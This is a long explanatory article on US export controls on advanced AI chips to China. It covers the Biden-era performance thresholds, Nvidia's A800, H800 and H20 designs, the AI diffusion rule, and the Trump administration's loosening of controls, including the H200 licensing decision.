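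In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan argued that the United States could not enforce a promise to use chips only for peaceful purposes, because Chinese technology companies have deep ties to the military. He said the controls should exempt chips for uses such as gaming, and that he did not want to keep Chinese patients from having AI doctors.

That is a fair reason for restricting chips used mainly in data centres, but it doesn't establish when the restrictions should stop. Officials told to stay two generations ahead can stop once they have that lead, but officials seeking "as large of a lead as possible" can justify another restriction every time China catches up a little. One former senior official said the small yard meant "too many things to too many people, even within the administration".

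### Weapons, language models and AGI

The officials who supported the controls had different dangers in mind, but in public they talked mostly about weapons. Chhabra told ChinaTalk in 2025 that this was "the easiest thing for people to understand", because the chips go into computers that help to design weapons and model nuclear explosions. He added that this work used too few chips for export controls to really affect it. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, guessed that it took 1 or 2% of them. Chhabra said the development of language models had been a "big focus" inside the government.

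He gave little hint of this in public at the time. At an event a week before the rule came out, recorded in Brookings' *Global China* (2022), he listed the computing technologies that mattered most to the administration. He named microelectronics and some quantum technologies, then AI applications "to some degree". He may have been hiding the plan, which was still secret. Language models may also have become more important in his memory since OpenAI released ChatGPT, eight weeks after the rule.

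The rule suggests that he was telling the truth in 2025. If the government had cared only about nuclear modelling, it could have concentrated on Chinese weapons laboratories, which it had been putting on the Entity List for years. A ban on selling the best chips to anyone in China makes more sense if the aim was to limit the whole country's computing power for AI.

Some officials told WIRED that they were thinking further ahead, to AGI. The Carnegie Endowment says that Biden's officials in general believed controls were essential to winning a race to AGI. It does not cite an interview for this, and Buchanan has said that the controls never depended on AGI.

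Sullivan was somewhere in between. He told The Cognitive Revolution that AI demonstrations early in his time in office had made an impression on him, and that he had treated transformative AI within a few years as a real possibility. But he did not think it was certain even by 2030, and said he had trouble with "big abstractions" such as AI that keeps improving itself. He said the original purpose of the controls was to avoid supplying China, a serious competitor, with something it could use to gain a military or intelligence advantage. Language models then changed his view of "what exactly is inside the yard".

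These differences helped the hawks in 2022, because a Pentagon official worried about missiles and a White House official worried about AGI could support the same rule without having to convince each other. But the public explanation was weaker than the private one. Companies and foreign governments heard mostly about weapons, and could reasonably ask why the United States needed to stop nearly all sales of a commercial product when military uses were such a small part of the total.

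### Acting before the allies agreed

Like the commission, Chhabra warned at the Brookings event that a control is pointless if a foreign company takes over the American company's sales. For chipmaking machines, the companies most likely to do so were ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The United States had been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments for months, and both were reluctant.

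The White House went ahead anyway and acted alone, which Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, called a "down payment". American toolmakers therefore lost business with no guarantee that their rivals would stop selling.

The gamble largely worked. Alarmed allies and companies called the White House almost as soon as the rule appeared, and the talks with the Dutch and the Japanese sped up. In January 2023, around the time Biden received the prime ministers of both countries, Sullivan held separate meetings with their national security advisers at Blair House, the government's guest house. He gave them three arrows stitched together on white cloth, a reference to a Japanese parable in which one arrow snaps easily but three together do not. By the end of the month, both governments had agreed to introduce their own controls.

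None of the three governments published the agreement, and each wrote its own rules. Japan's took effect in July 2023 and the main Dutch ones in September, almost a year after the American rule. The delay gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up. The governments also disagreed about which machines and Chinese companies to cover, and about whether engineers could keep servicing machines already in China. According to The Wire China, the American rules were stricter on all these points. The Dutch and the Japanese later tightened their rules, but by less than Washington wanted.

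The hawks could count on allied countries to cooperate only as long as Washington kept pressing them. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, said Japan's main aim was to prevent China from developing AI for military use. But he also called China "the golden market", and said his government had decided it could accept losing sales there more easily than a conflict with the United States.

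## How did the Biden controls work, and why were they extended?

The October 2022 rule turned Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead into numbers that exporters could check. BIS set limits on chip performance, and exporters needed a licence to sell China anything above them, which the government would normally refuse. Nvidia soon redesigned its chips to fit within the limits, while Chinese companies bought chips through other countries or tried to make their own. Officials responded by repeatedly extending the controls. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, they set terms for selling AI chips almost everywhere, and some people who badly wanted to beat China thought this went too far.

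### Two thresholds and a slower link

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence only if it reached two thresholds at once. One was for arithmetic:

processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

The threshold was 4,800. Multiplying operations per second by bit length makes chips comparable, because a chip can typically do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Kendler (2022), *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, a briefing by the BIS official responsible for the rule, gave the equivalent threshold of 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits (300 × 16 = 4,800).

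BIS set the other threshold, for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, at 600 gigabytes per second. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly share their results, so chips with slow links spend much of their time waiting. Fast links make a chip suitable for data centres and supercomputers (Fortune, 2023). A gaming chip may do a great deal of arithmetic but seldom needs fast links, so BIS could avoid affecting gamers by restricting only chips that met both thresholds.

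The specifications that Nvidia published for its A100 show why the chip needed a licence:

312 trillion operations × 16 bits = 4,992 (above 4,800)

link speed = 600 gigabytes per second (exactly at the threshold)

The A100 only just met the thresholds for arithmetic and link speed, so officials had evidently set them with that chip in mind. They had also hinted at the criteria in August 2022, when their private warning to Nvidia mentioned both measures. Nvidia had a substitute, the A800, in production by the third quarter. It did as much arithmetic as the A100, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, as Euronews (2022) reported. The rule also covered chips that someone could reprogram to reach 600, so Nvidia stressed that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit. Nvidia then slowed the links of the H100 in the same way and sold the result as the H800.

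Slower links turned out to be a mild handicap, partly because engineers can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data. By late 2023, Chinese companies were training AI on the H800 without significant problems, according to Tom's Hardware. The H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the government blocked it, according to *The H20 Problem* by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

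### The argument over the 2023 threshold

Officials spent months of 2023 arguing about where to set the new limit. Gina Raimondo's Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia keep selling China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, The Wire China reports, but the White House and the Defense, State and Energy departments rejected this. Raimondo supported extending the rules to more countries, but her proposal would have preserved some of China's dependence on American chips that the Treasury had wanted to keep in 2022.

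Republicans in Congress, however, were pushing for stricter controls. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a review in 2023 that accused BIS of too often putting the "economic and commercial considerations of single companies" before national security.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, warned that stricter limits would cause American industry "a permanent loss of opportunities" to compete in one of the world's largest markets, according to Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China*. She conceded that Nvidia's revenue would not suffer immediately. Its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of Nvidia's total revenue fell from 21% to 13%. The immediate harm looks small on these figures, but Kress was talking about the longer term, when Chinese chipmakers might have taken Nvidia's place.

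The company has also argued that selling commercial chips is no more dangerous than selling jetliners or pickup trucks, which governments do not restrict in this way. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security had already written that it expected the largest AI models to help design weapons of mass destruction, guide hypersonic missiles, recognise targets and carry out cyberattacks. A truck has limited military uses, but in the bureau's view one batch of chips could train a model with many.

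### How the H20 stayed legal

In the October 2023 rule, BIS stopped counting link speed and relied on two other measures. The first was much the same as before, with a clearer definition:

total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

AI chips mainly multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. The industry counts each such step as two operations, so the formula begins with a 2. The A800 can do 156 trillion steps per second at 16 bits, which gives it a score of 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. Because link speed no longer counted, the A800 now needed a licence.

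The second measure compared a chip's power with its size:

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

BIS added the density threshold so that buyers could not simply connect a larger number of smaller chips. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, according to Nvidia, and the A800 uses the same silicon, so both have a density of 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04. If Nvidia had cut the design into three equal chips, each would have had a performance of only 1,664, far below 4,800. But its density would still have been 6.04, and BIS required a licence for data-centre chips above 1,600 if their density was at least 5.92. If Nvidia had cut the design into four, each chip would have had a performance of 1,248 and avoided that requirement, but the buyer would have had to connect four times as many chips.

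BIS also created a middle category for less powerful data-centre chips. A seller could ship these to China 25 days after notifying BIS, unless officials objected.

| What the seller had to do | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Get a licence, normally refused | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Get a licence, normally refused | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notify BIS and wait | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
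| Notify BIS and wait | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |
| Nothing | Below all of these | Below all of these |

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fall into the last row. It can do 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and Nvidia made it from the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with an area of 814 square millimetres:

148 × 16 = 2,368 (below 2,400)

2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91 (below 3.2)

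Only 78 of the chip's 144 processing blocks work, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. The idle blocks helped Nvidia because the formula counts the chip's whole area, including the idle parts. A smaller chip with the same performance and no idle blocks would have had to go through BIS if its area were 740 square millimetres or less.

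Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) published the H20's specifications in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* about three weeks after the rule came out. They had thought officials had closed every conceivable loophole, so they were surprised to find Nvidia "perfectly straddling the line". They also reported that the H20 is more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, although it can do only about 15% as much arithmetic per second.

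This is possible because training a model usually depends on how fast a chip does arithmetic, which the rule limited, while running a trained model usually depends on how fast the chip can read from its memory, which the rule did not limit. The H20 reads 4 terabytes per second, about twice as much as the best A100. Its links to other chips run at 900 gigabytes per second, 1.5 times the speed that had put the A100 under control in 2022. BIS had mainly been trying to stop China from training powerful models. A year after the rule, developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering, and they came to need a larger share of their chips for running models.

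The rule's fixed limits became stricter in effect as American chips improved. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit arithmetic performance of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled about every 1.43 years. If that continued for four years, the best American chip would be about seven times as powerful as at the start (2 to the power of 4 ÷ 1.43), while the best chip for China would stay the same. The paper put the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times before the second Trump administration moved to loosen the rules.

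So BIS didn't need to get the line exactly right for the American lead in hardware to grow. But an error could still do a lot of harm in the meantime. Kendler later told The Wire China that drawing the line was "a fraught process" and that officials had to keep updating the rules as their information changed. Biden officials say they would eventually have banned the H20 too, but they left office without doing so, and the chip became a problem for Trump.

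### Closing the other routes

The chip limits could work only if Chinese factories could not make replacements, so in 2022 BIS also restricted American tools and parts for any factory in China capable of making certain advanced chips. For processors, this meant chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below that used three-dimensional transistors. BIS set separate limits for memory chips. It also restricted parts that Chinese companies could use to build their own chipmaking machines.

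American citizens, residents and companies now needed a licence to help such factories, even when the equipment came from abroad. This mattered because Americans helped install and service foreign machines. One commenter warned BIS that some people might give up their citizenship to keep working for Chinese chipmakers. BIS answered that it "highly discourages" this but had no authority over immigration.

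Foreign toolmakers were harder to stop, as the talks with the Dutch and the Japanese had shown. In December 2024, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced chipmaking tools made abroad with American technology, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands. The rule therefore applied mainly to factories in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, where American toolmakers also had operations. The exemption let Washington avoid a fight with its two most important partners, but left it dependent on them to restrict their own companies.

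In October 2023, BIS moved to restrict Chinese companies from buying chips outside China. Reports had shown some of them ordering chips through foreign subsidiaries or using data centres abroad. BIS extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. It would generally approve sales to local buyers, but would normally refuse sales to buyers with a headquarters or parent company in China. Subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence even in countries outside this group.

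BIS did not stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips over the internet. It asked cloud companies for advice on checking their customers' identities but did not settle the matter. Bessent was still trying to close that loophole in 2026.

The December 2024 rule also controlled high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside a processor. AI processors need it because other memory supplies data too slowly. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States made it in quantity, and China was struggling to produce its own. BIS controlled memory that moved more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included every type of high-bandwidth memory then in production.

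Restricting memory had become urgent because Huawei already had processors that it could not turn into useful AI chips without the memory. According to IFP, Huawei had used shell companies to obtain more than two million of these processors from TSMC, in violation of American controls. BIS followed in January 2025 with a rule that made chip factories treat orders for advanced chips as orders for restricted AI chips unless they had good evidence otherwise. The memory rule stopped Chinese companies from ordering memory separately, but it did not cover memory already attached to a processor, so they could still buy 96 gigabytes of it in each H20.

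Americans could still finance Chinese AI companies under these measures. Biden signed an order to restrict such investment in August 2023, and the Treasury's rules took effect on 2 January 2025. The rules banned some investments in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI, and required investors to report others. Officials were more concerned about the advice, contacts and reputation that American investors bring than about the money, which China had in abundance.

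The Treasury banned investment in Chinese companies developing AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, or more than 10²⁴ if trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences. Investors had to report deals involving models trained with more than 10²³ operations. The Treasury also banned investment in AI intended for military or mass-surveillance use, regardless of how much computing was used to train it. Most purchases of publicly traded shares were exempt, since small shareholders give a company little advice.

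### Microsoft, G42 and the Emirates

In 2024, officials had to decide how freely to sell chips to countries that were neither close allies nor adversaries. That April, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, was also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. G42 had worked closely with Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, but had promised to remove their equipment. It planned to run its services on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft would need export licences to install advanced chips in the Emirates.

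Raimondo believed that the United States should share its AI technology with such partners so that China could not become their main supplier. CNAS's *A Fight Among China Hawks Could Imperil U.S. AI Dominance* (2024) places this view in a wider effort that also covered network equipment and a railway for African copper. The G42 deal was a good example of her aim, because a company that had depended partly on China was switching to American suppliers in return for access to American chips.

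Officials at the NSC and the Defense Department were more cautious. They worried that G42 might pass chips or technical knowledge to its former Chinese partners, or let them use its data centres. Even if G42 kept every promise, they feared, the United States would be helping to build large amounts of computing power in a country with its own ties to Beijing. By October 2024, national security officials were quietly reviewing Microsoft's licences, and reports suggested that the Commerce Department might limit chip sales to the Emirates and other countries.

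CNAS sided with Raimondo and recommended "rolling the dice" on partnerships like G42, acknowledging the risk that the cautious officials saw. The case for taking that risk depended largely on whether China could supply the Gulf if the United States refused. In late 2024 it probably could not do so on a large scale. In Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China*, the historian Chris Miller said that SMIC's best chips were about as good as those TSMC had made five years earlier. Chinese factories also could not meet domestic demand for AI chips. Washington therefore had room to bargain for strict conditions, though perhaps only for a limited time.

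The administration settled this case in December 2024 by allowing Microsoft to send advanced chips to a data centre it would operate itself in the Emirates, as long as it kept out people from countries under American arms embargoes, including China. Officials still had no general policy for the many similar requests that would follow.

### The diffusion rule

BIS published that policy on 13 January 2025 as the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, where "diffusion" means the spread of a technology around the world. Officials wanted to stop chips reaching China through other countries while letting American companies sell them widely. They also wanted most of the world's largest AI data centres to remain in the United States and the countries it trusted most.

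The framework divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy AI chips almost without limit. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most countries were in the third group, and each received a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance for the three years to 2027. An H100 counts as about 15,800 units, so each country could import roughly 50,000 of them, or twice as many if its government signed an agreement with Washington.

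American cloud companies that obtained a special status and met security requirements could build data centres in middle-group countries without drawing on the national quotas. They had to keep at least half of their advanced computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. This followed Raimondo's strategy of letting the rest of the world use American AI, preferably in data centres run by American companies, but added limits. BIS also restricted exports of model weights for the first time, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless their developers had published the weights.

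Michael Horowitz, who worked on the rule at the Defense Department, told The Wire China that selling more American technology abroad makes it more likely that some will reach China, but restricting sales leaves more room for Chinese companies to fill. Nobody could show that a limit of 50,000 chips per country struck the right balance, and the right limit would change whenever Huawei increased its production.

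The loudest critics also wanted America to stay ahead. Before the rule came out, Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, argued that it would "cede the AI market to China" and divide America from its partners, Axios reported. He had a point about partners, because BIS put Poland, a NATO ally, in the middle group. His prediction about the market was less convincing in the short term, for the same reason that China was unlikely to replace American chips in the Gulf.

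Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret. Companies had also complained in 2022 about the process, asking BIS for more consultation and more time. BIS replied then that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers six months to stockpile. That answer was convincing for a sudden ban on sales to China, but less so for a permanent system covering countries such as Poland and Brazil. Under the new rule, BIS exempted ordinary customers' orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year from the national quotas.

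Jensen Huang disputed the need for such a system, saying there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That was hard to believe even then, since Axios described a thriving black market for Nvidia's chips in China, and the economist Samuel Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, wrote a report on the smuggling in March 2025. Hammond said that Nvidia asked him for a meeting within an hour, and that its staff told him there was no evidence of diversion.

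BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the diffusion rule. Trump's Commerce Department announced two days before the deadline that it would not enforce the rule.

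## Why did the hawks lose ground in Trump's second term?

People who worked on export controls expected Trump's second administration to be tougher on China than Biden's. Within a year, the Trump administration had dropped the diffusion rule, let Nvidia resume selling the H20 in return for a share of the revenue, and agreed to license the H200, a chip almost six times as powerful. During 2025 the hawks lost many of the posts and offices they had used to shape policy. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks also countered them with a serious argument that selling chips to China would help America win.

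### Empty offices

On his first day back in office, Trump told the State and Commerce departments to "eliminate loopholes in existing export controls", according to Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). Mike Waltz became national security adviser, and Marco Rubio, a leading China hawk in the Senate, became secretary of state. David Feith took over the technology work at the NSC that Tarun Chhabra had led under Biden. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that people had "a pretty unified sense" that the new team would quickly do what it had accused Biden's team of failing to do. Technology companies seem to have expected the same. When the administration asked for advice on AI strategy that March, no major company dared to suggest giving China leading American hardware, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

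In April, Laura Loomer, a far-right activist who campaigns against officials she considers disloyal to Trump, met the president in the Oval Office with Waltz present. Fortune (2025) reported that over the next two days the White House fired Feith, at least two other senior NSC officials and several junior ones. Michigan Public's *Trump downplays the role of far-right activist in firings of NSC staff* (2025) reports that Trump played down Loomer's influence. The other two senior officials worked on intelligence and relations with Congress, so the firings were probably not about chips.

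Trump removed Waltz on 1 May, after Waltz mistakenly let a journalist into a private group chat in which officials discussed air strikes on Yemen. His dismissal wasn't about chips either. Rubio, also a hawk, became acting national security adviser while remaining secretary of state. He now held two of the most important jobs in foreign policy, but had far fewer specialists to help him.

The administration closed the NSC's technology directorate and replaced it with a team focused on supply chains. In July Rubio's State Department closed the office of its special envoy for critical and emerging technology, which had helped coordinate chip and AI policy. A former official there said even Trump's political appointees were "apoplectic". The department said it had cut duplication without losing important skills.

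BIS lost at least 30% of the staff who write export control policy and review licences. Some resigned, and others lost their jobs in cuts by DOGE, the cost-cutting operation Elon Musk led. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had limited access to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and officials elsewhere drafted some important controls without BIS staff. Another former official compared the result to running nuclear non-proliferation policy with no physicists. A few people, above all Lutnick and Sacks, increasingly made the decisions about AI.

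Not all of this helped Nvidia. A backlog of tens of thousands of licence applications kept some chips and tools out of China, more or less by accident. The administration also proposed a 59% increase in the bureau's funding. But work on a long-term strategy for AI chips slowed, and companies faced fewer informed officials.

### The case for selling

Sacks calls himself a China hawk. He wanted America to win the AI race and saw a strong argument for keeping Nvidia's newest chips from China, but he disagreed with the hawks about how to tell who is winning. He judges by market share. He thinks America will have won if its chips and models have 80% of the world market in five years, and lost if that share belongs to Huawei's chips and the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. In his view, Biden's officials drove Gulf customers towards Huawei whenever they refused them chips.

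Huang's version of the argument depends on software. Most AI developers write programs with CUDA, a set of tools that works only on Nvidia's chips. The more people use CUDA, the more software exists for it, and the harder it is to switch. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang said that half the world's AI developers are in China. He argued that if they can't buy Nvidia's chips, they will write for Huawei's. Chinese companies give many of their models away, so those models will spread to the Middle East and the developing world, and if they run best on Huawei's chips, customers there will want those chips too. American controls would then have protected Huawei's home market and helped it sell abroad.

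He added that the controls couldn't work anyway. China has plenty of electricity, so its companies can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, and he thought it already had enough computing power to train the models that worried the hawks. In his view, the United States was therefore giving up a huge market for very little. Huang said Nvidia's share of China's market for AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China to 0%*).

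The argument for keeping China dependent on American chips is better than the hawks sometimes admit. It holds even if the dependence is temporary, because Huawei has less to invest in each year that Chinese companies spend their money with Nvidia. In 2022, Treasury officials had wanted to preserve the dependence as leverage in negotiations. Sacks and Huang also pointed to a worldwide contest over whose technology other countries would build on.

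Patel pointed out a tension in Huang's argument, which held both that Chinese developers badly wanted Nvidia's chips because they were better and that China would manage just as well without them. Huang replied that people settle for what is available when they can't get something better. That explains why customers would switch to Huawei, but it also implies that American chips would leave Chinese developers better equipped. Patel also said that Apple and Tesla had sold excellent products in China for years without preventing strong Chinese rivals from emerging. Huang answered that computing is different because software ties people to a chip, and nothing similar ties them to a car. But Patel noted that Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip.

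If Huawei can't make enough chips, Nvidia's sales will add to China's computing power and take hardly any business from Huawei. The Institute for Progress, which favours the controls, collected estimates that put Huawei's output in 2025 at 1 to 4% of American companies' production. The two officials with most influence over the policy disagreed about how many chips China could make, the fact that mattered most to it. Lutnick told Congress in June that China would make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. Sacks, however, attacked Biden's officials for assuming that China couldn't make enough to export.

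Biden had set a fixed limit on the chips Nvidia could sell China, but Trump's officials seemed to want a sliding scale, on which Nvidia could sell China better chips as Huawei's improved. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, published after the H20 reversal, points out that such a policy would give Beijing an extra reason to support Huawei, because each better Huawei chip would also get China a better Nvidia chip.

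### The H20 and the magnets

Trump's first big decision on chips pleased the hawks. On 9 April 2025 his administration told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The same day, Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%. China had just put export controls on seven rare earths, metals needed for the strong magnets in cars, robots and weapons.

The Commerce Department then announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The accelerationists had wanted the rule rescinded, but BIS also gave the hawks something that day by warning companies of the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips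 and of letting American chips train Chinese models.

BIS also promised a replacement rule. By July officials were unsure whether to issue one, partly because having no rule left Trump freer in trade talks, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025). None had appeared by the following April. Instead the administration negotiated with one country at a time. The United Arab Emirates secured access to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). Biden's standard quota would have allowed the Emirates roughly 50,000 H100s over three years, not counting data centres run by approved American cloud companies.

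Meanwhile, a shortage of rare earths had led American manufacturers to begin shutting down operations, as CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* describes. China was issuing export licences slowly to push Washington back into negotiations. In May the administration retaliated by restricting sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in July, after Beijing agreed to resume some shipments.

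The administration next moved to lift its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Huang met Trump on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences. Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (Malay Mail, 2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the ban a "negotiating chip". In June, however, he had denied to Congress that the administration was trading chips for magnets, and had cited the H20 ban as proof that it was tightening controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025).

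In August Trump announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. He had asked for 20%, but Huang bargained him down. The payment was a strange condition for a security control, since it wouldn't reduce any danger the chips posed in Chinese hands, and without such a danger the government had no security reason to restrict them. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. By late August officials still hadn't written the arrangement into a rule, and Nvidia's finance chief said the company could ship some licensed chips without paying.

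Matt Axelrod, who had run export enforcement at BIS under Biden, pointed to a diplomatic drawback. China had always claimed that the United States used export controls for economic advantage, and American officials had always denied it. Now Trump's cabinet was agreeing with China's claim on the record. Democrats on the House China committee made a similar complaint in a letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025).

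Lutnick had also made things harder for Nvidia. In mid-July, soon after the news that H20 sales would resume, he said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, as Fortune (2025) reported. In China the word recalls the opium that Britain forced the country to import in the nineteenth century. Phenomenal World reports that angry officials told developers not to buy the H20, and in September China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia's chips. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) concluded that the American ban had given Beijing what it wanted by reserving the market for Chinese chipmakers. But lifting the ban won't do much to open that market if Beijing will reserve it for them anyway.

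### A plan that both camps could quote

The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, shortly after Nvidia announced the return of the H20. Much of what the plan said about export controls was similar to Biden's policy. It called denying adversaries advanced computing power a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security". It recommended new controls on parts for chipmaking machines and did not propose removing any existing controls.

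Sacks, Rubio and the science adviser Michael Kratsios signed the plan's introduction, which said that American chips, models and applications should become the global standard. The plan also encouraged companies to publish their models openly, although Chinese companies can download them too. Both hawks who opposed selling the H20 and Sacks, who favoured selling almost everywhere, could cite the plan.

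The two camps had not really agreed on why the controls existed. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the plan who left the government in August, told The Wire China that controls had little to do with stopping the Chinese military from using AI, and called that idea "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He said the military could get what it needed with or without the H20, and that the real contest was over ordinary business and consumer uses.

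### The defeat of the GAIN AI Act

Congress was more hawkish than the president. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under arms embargoes. Supporters presented it as "America first" to appeal to Trump. But American demand for AI chips was so strong that the bill would in effect have stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling these chips to China, as Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) explains.

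Microsoft, which buys huge numbers of these chips, supported the bill. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) describes Sacks urging Senate Republicans in September to drop it. The Senate passed it anyway as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but the House left it out of its version, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep it. White House officials lobbied against it in November, and the final text in early December omitted it. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* calls this a major win for the company, whose spending on federal lobbying rose nearly sevenfold between 2024 and 2025.

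Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that the negotiators were expected to keep a separate measure limiting American investment in Chinese technology, so Congress had not become more lenient toward China in general. On 4 December, six senators from both parties also introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would bar the government for at least 30 months from licensing chips better than those it already allowed. Some Republicans had stopped trusting Huang. Senator John Kennedy said he did not consider him an "objective, credible source" on the subject, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

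### How Trump came to allow the H200

The hawks had won one important fight that autumn. Nvidia wanted to sell China the B30A, a cut-down version of its best chip, the Blackwell-generation B300. Trump had said in August that he might allow a Blackwell chip with "30% to 50%" taken off. Before Trump met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, Rubio, Lutnick and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, opposed the idea. Trump didn't raise it with Xi, and in November he ruled out selling Blackwell chips to China.

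Rubio and Bessent were by then working on a wider system of export controls and believed Trump agreed with it, according to Mint. Then Huang called the president and recommended selling the H200, the best chip of the previous generation. The White House sent word that the restrictions were off and chip sales should go ahead. Officials complained that one conversation had undone months of planning. Lutnick, who had opposed the Blackwell sale, this time saw merit in Huang's case. Trump announced his decision on 8 December.

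The officials who gave this account were anonymous, and they spoke a year later, when a scandal had badly damaged Huang. Officials who lost the argument may also prefer to believe that a phone call alone decided it. But the timing supports their account, because Huang also met Trump in person on 3 December, five days before the announcement.

BIS set the terms in January 2026. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it replaced the presumption that officials would refuse a licence with a case-by-case review. This applies to chips below two limits, 21,000 units of total processing performance and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory speed. The H200 fits comfortably:

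1,979 trillion operations × 8 bits = 15,832 (below 21,000)

memory speed = 4,800 gigabytes per second (below 6,500)

The first limit is more than four times the 4,800 that had triggered a near-certain refusal since 2023.

An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples of each shipment. The Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter has to name remote users in China and several other countries. The exporter must also certify that the exports won't delay any American customer's order. Preventing such delays was the main idea of the GAIN AI Act, but here it depends only on the exporter's promise.

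BIS also capped sales to China at half the number of the same chip sold for use in the United States. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s in the United States, which would put the cap at around one million. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the key question was whether China got a few hundred thousand such chips or several million, because the biggest models need tens or hundreds of thousands at once.

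The government's share rose to 25%, and officials began collecting it through an import duty, which avoided the ban on taxing exports, at least in form. Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, but the easier licensing applies only to chips exported from the United States after testing there. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the chips therefore have to enter the country first, and that Trump imposed a 25% duty on them.

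### Two weaker chips for one strong one

Saif Khan, who had helped to design Biden's controls, thought that arguing about how much to weaken a chip missed the point. Since buyers can connect more of the weaker chips, what counts is the total computing power and its price. Nvidia reportedly planned to give the B30A half the B300's performance at about half the price:

performance: 2 × ½ = 1

price: 2 × ½ = 1

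Two B30As would therefore match the performance of one B300 at the same price, apart from the cost of connecting more chips. The Institute for Progress estimated that this would add about 20% to the cost of a large training system. Khan told The Wire China that selling unlimited numbers of such chips was "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

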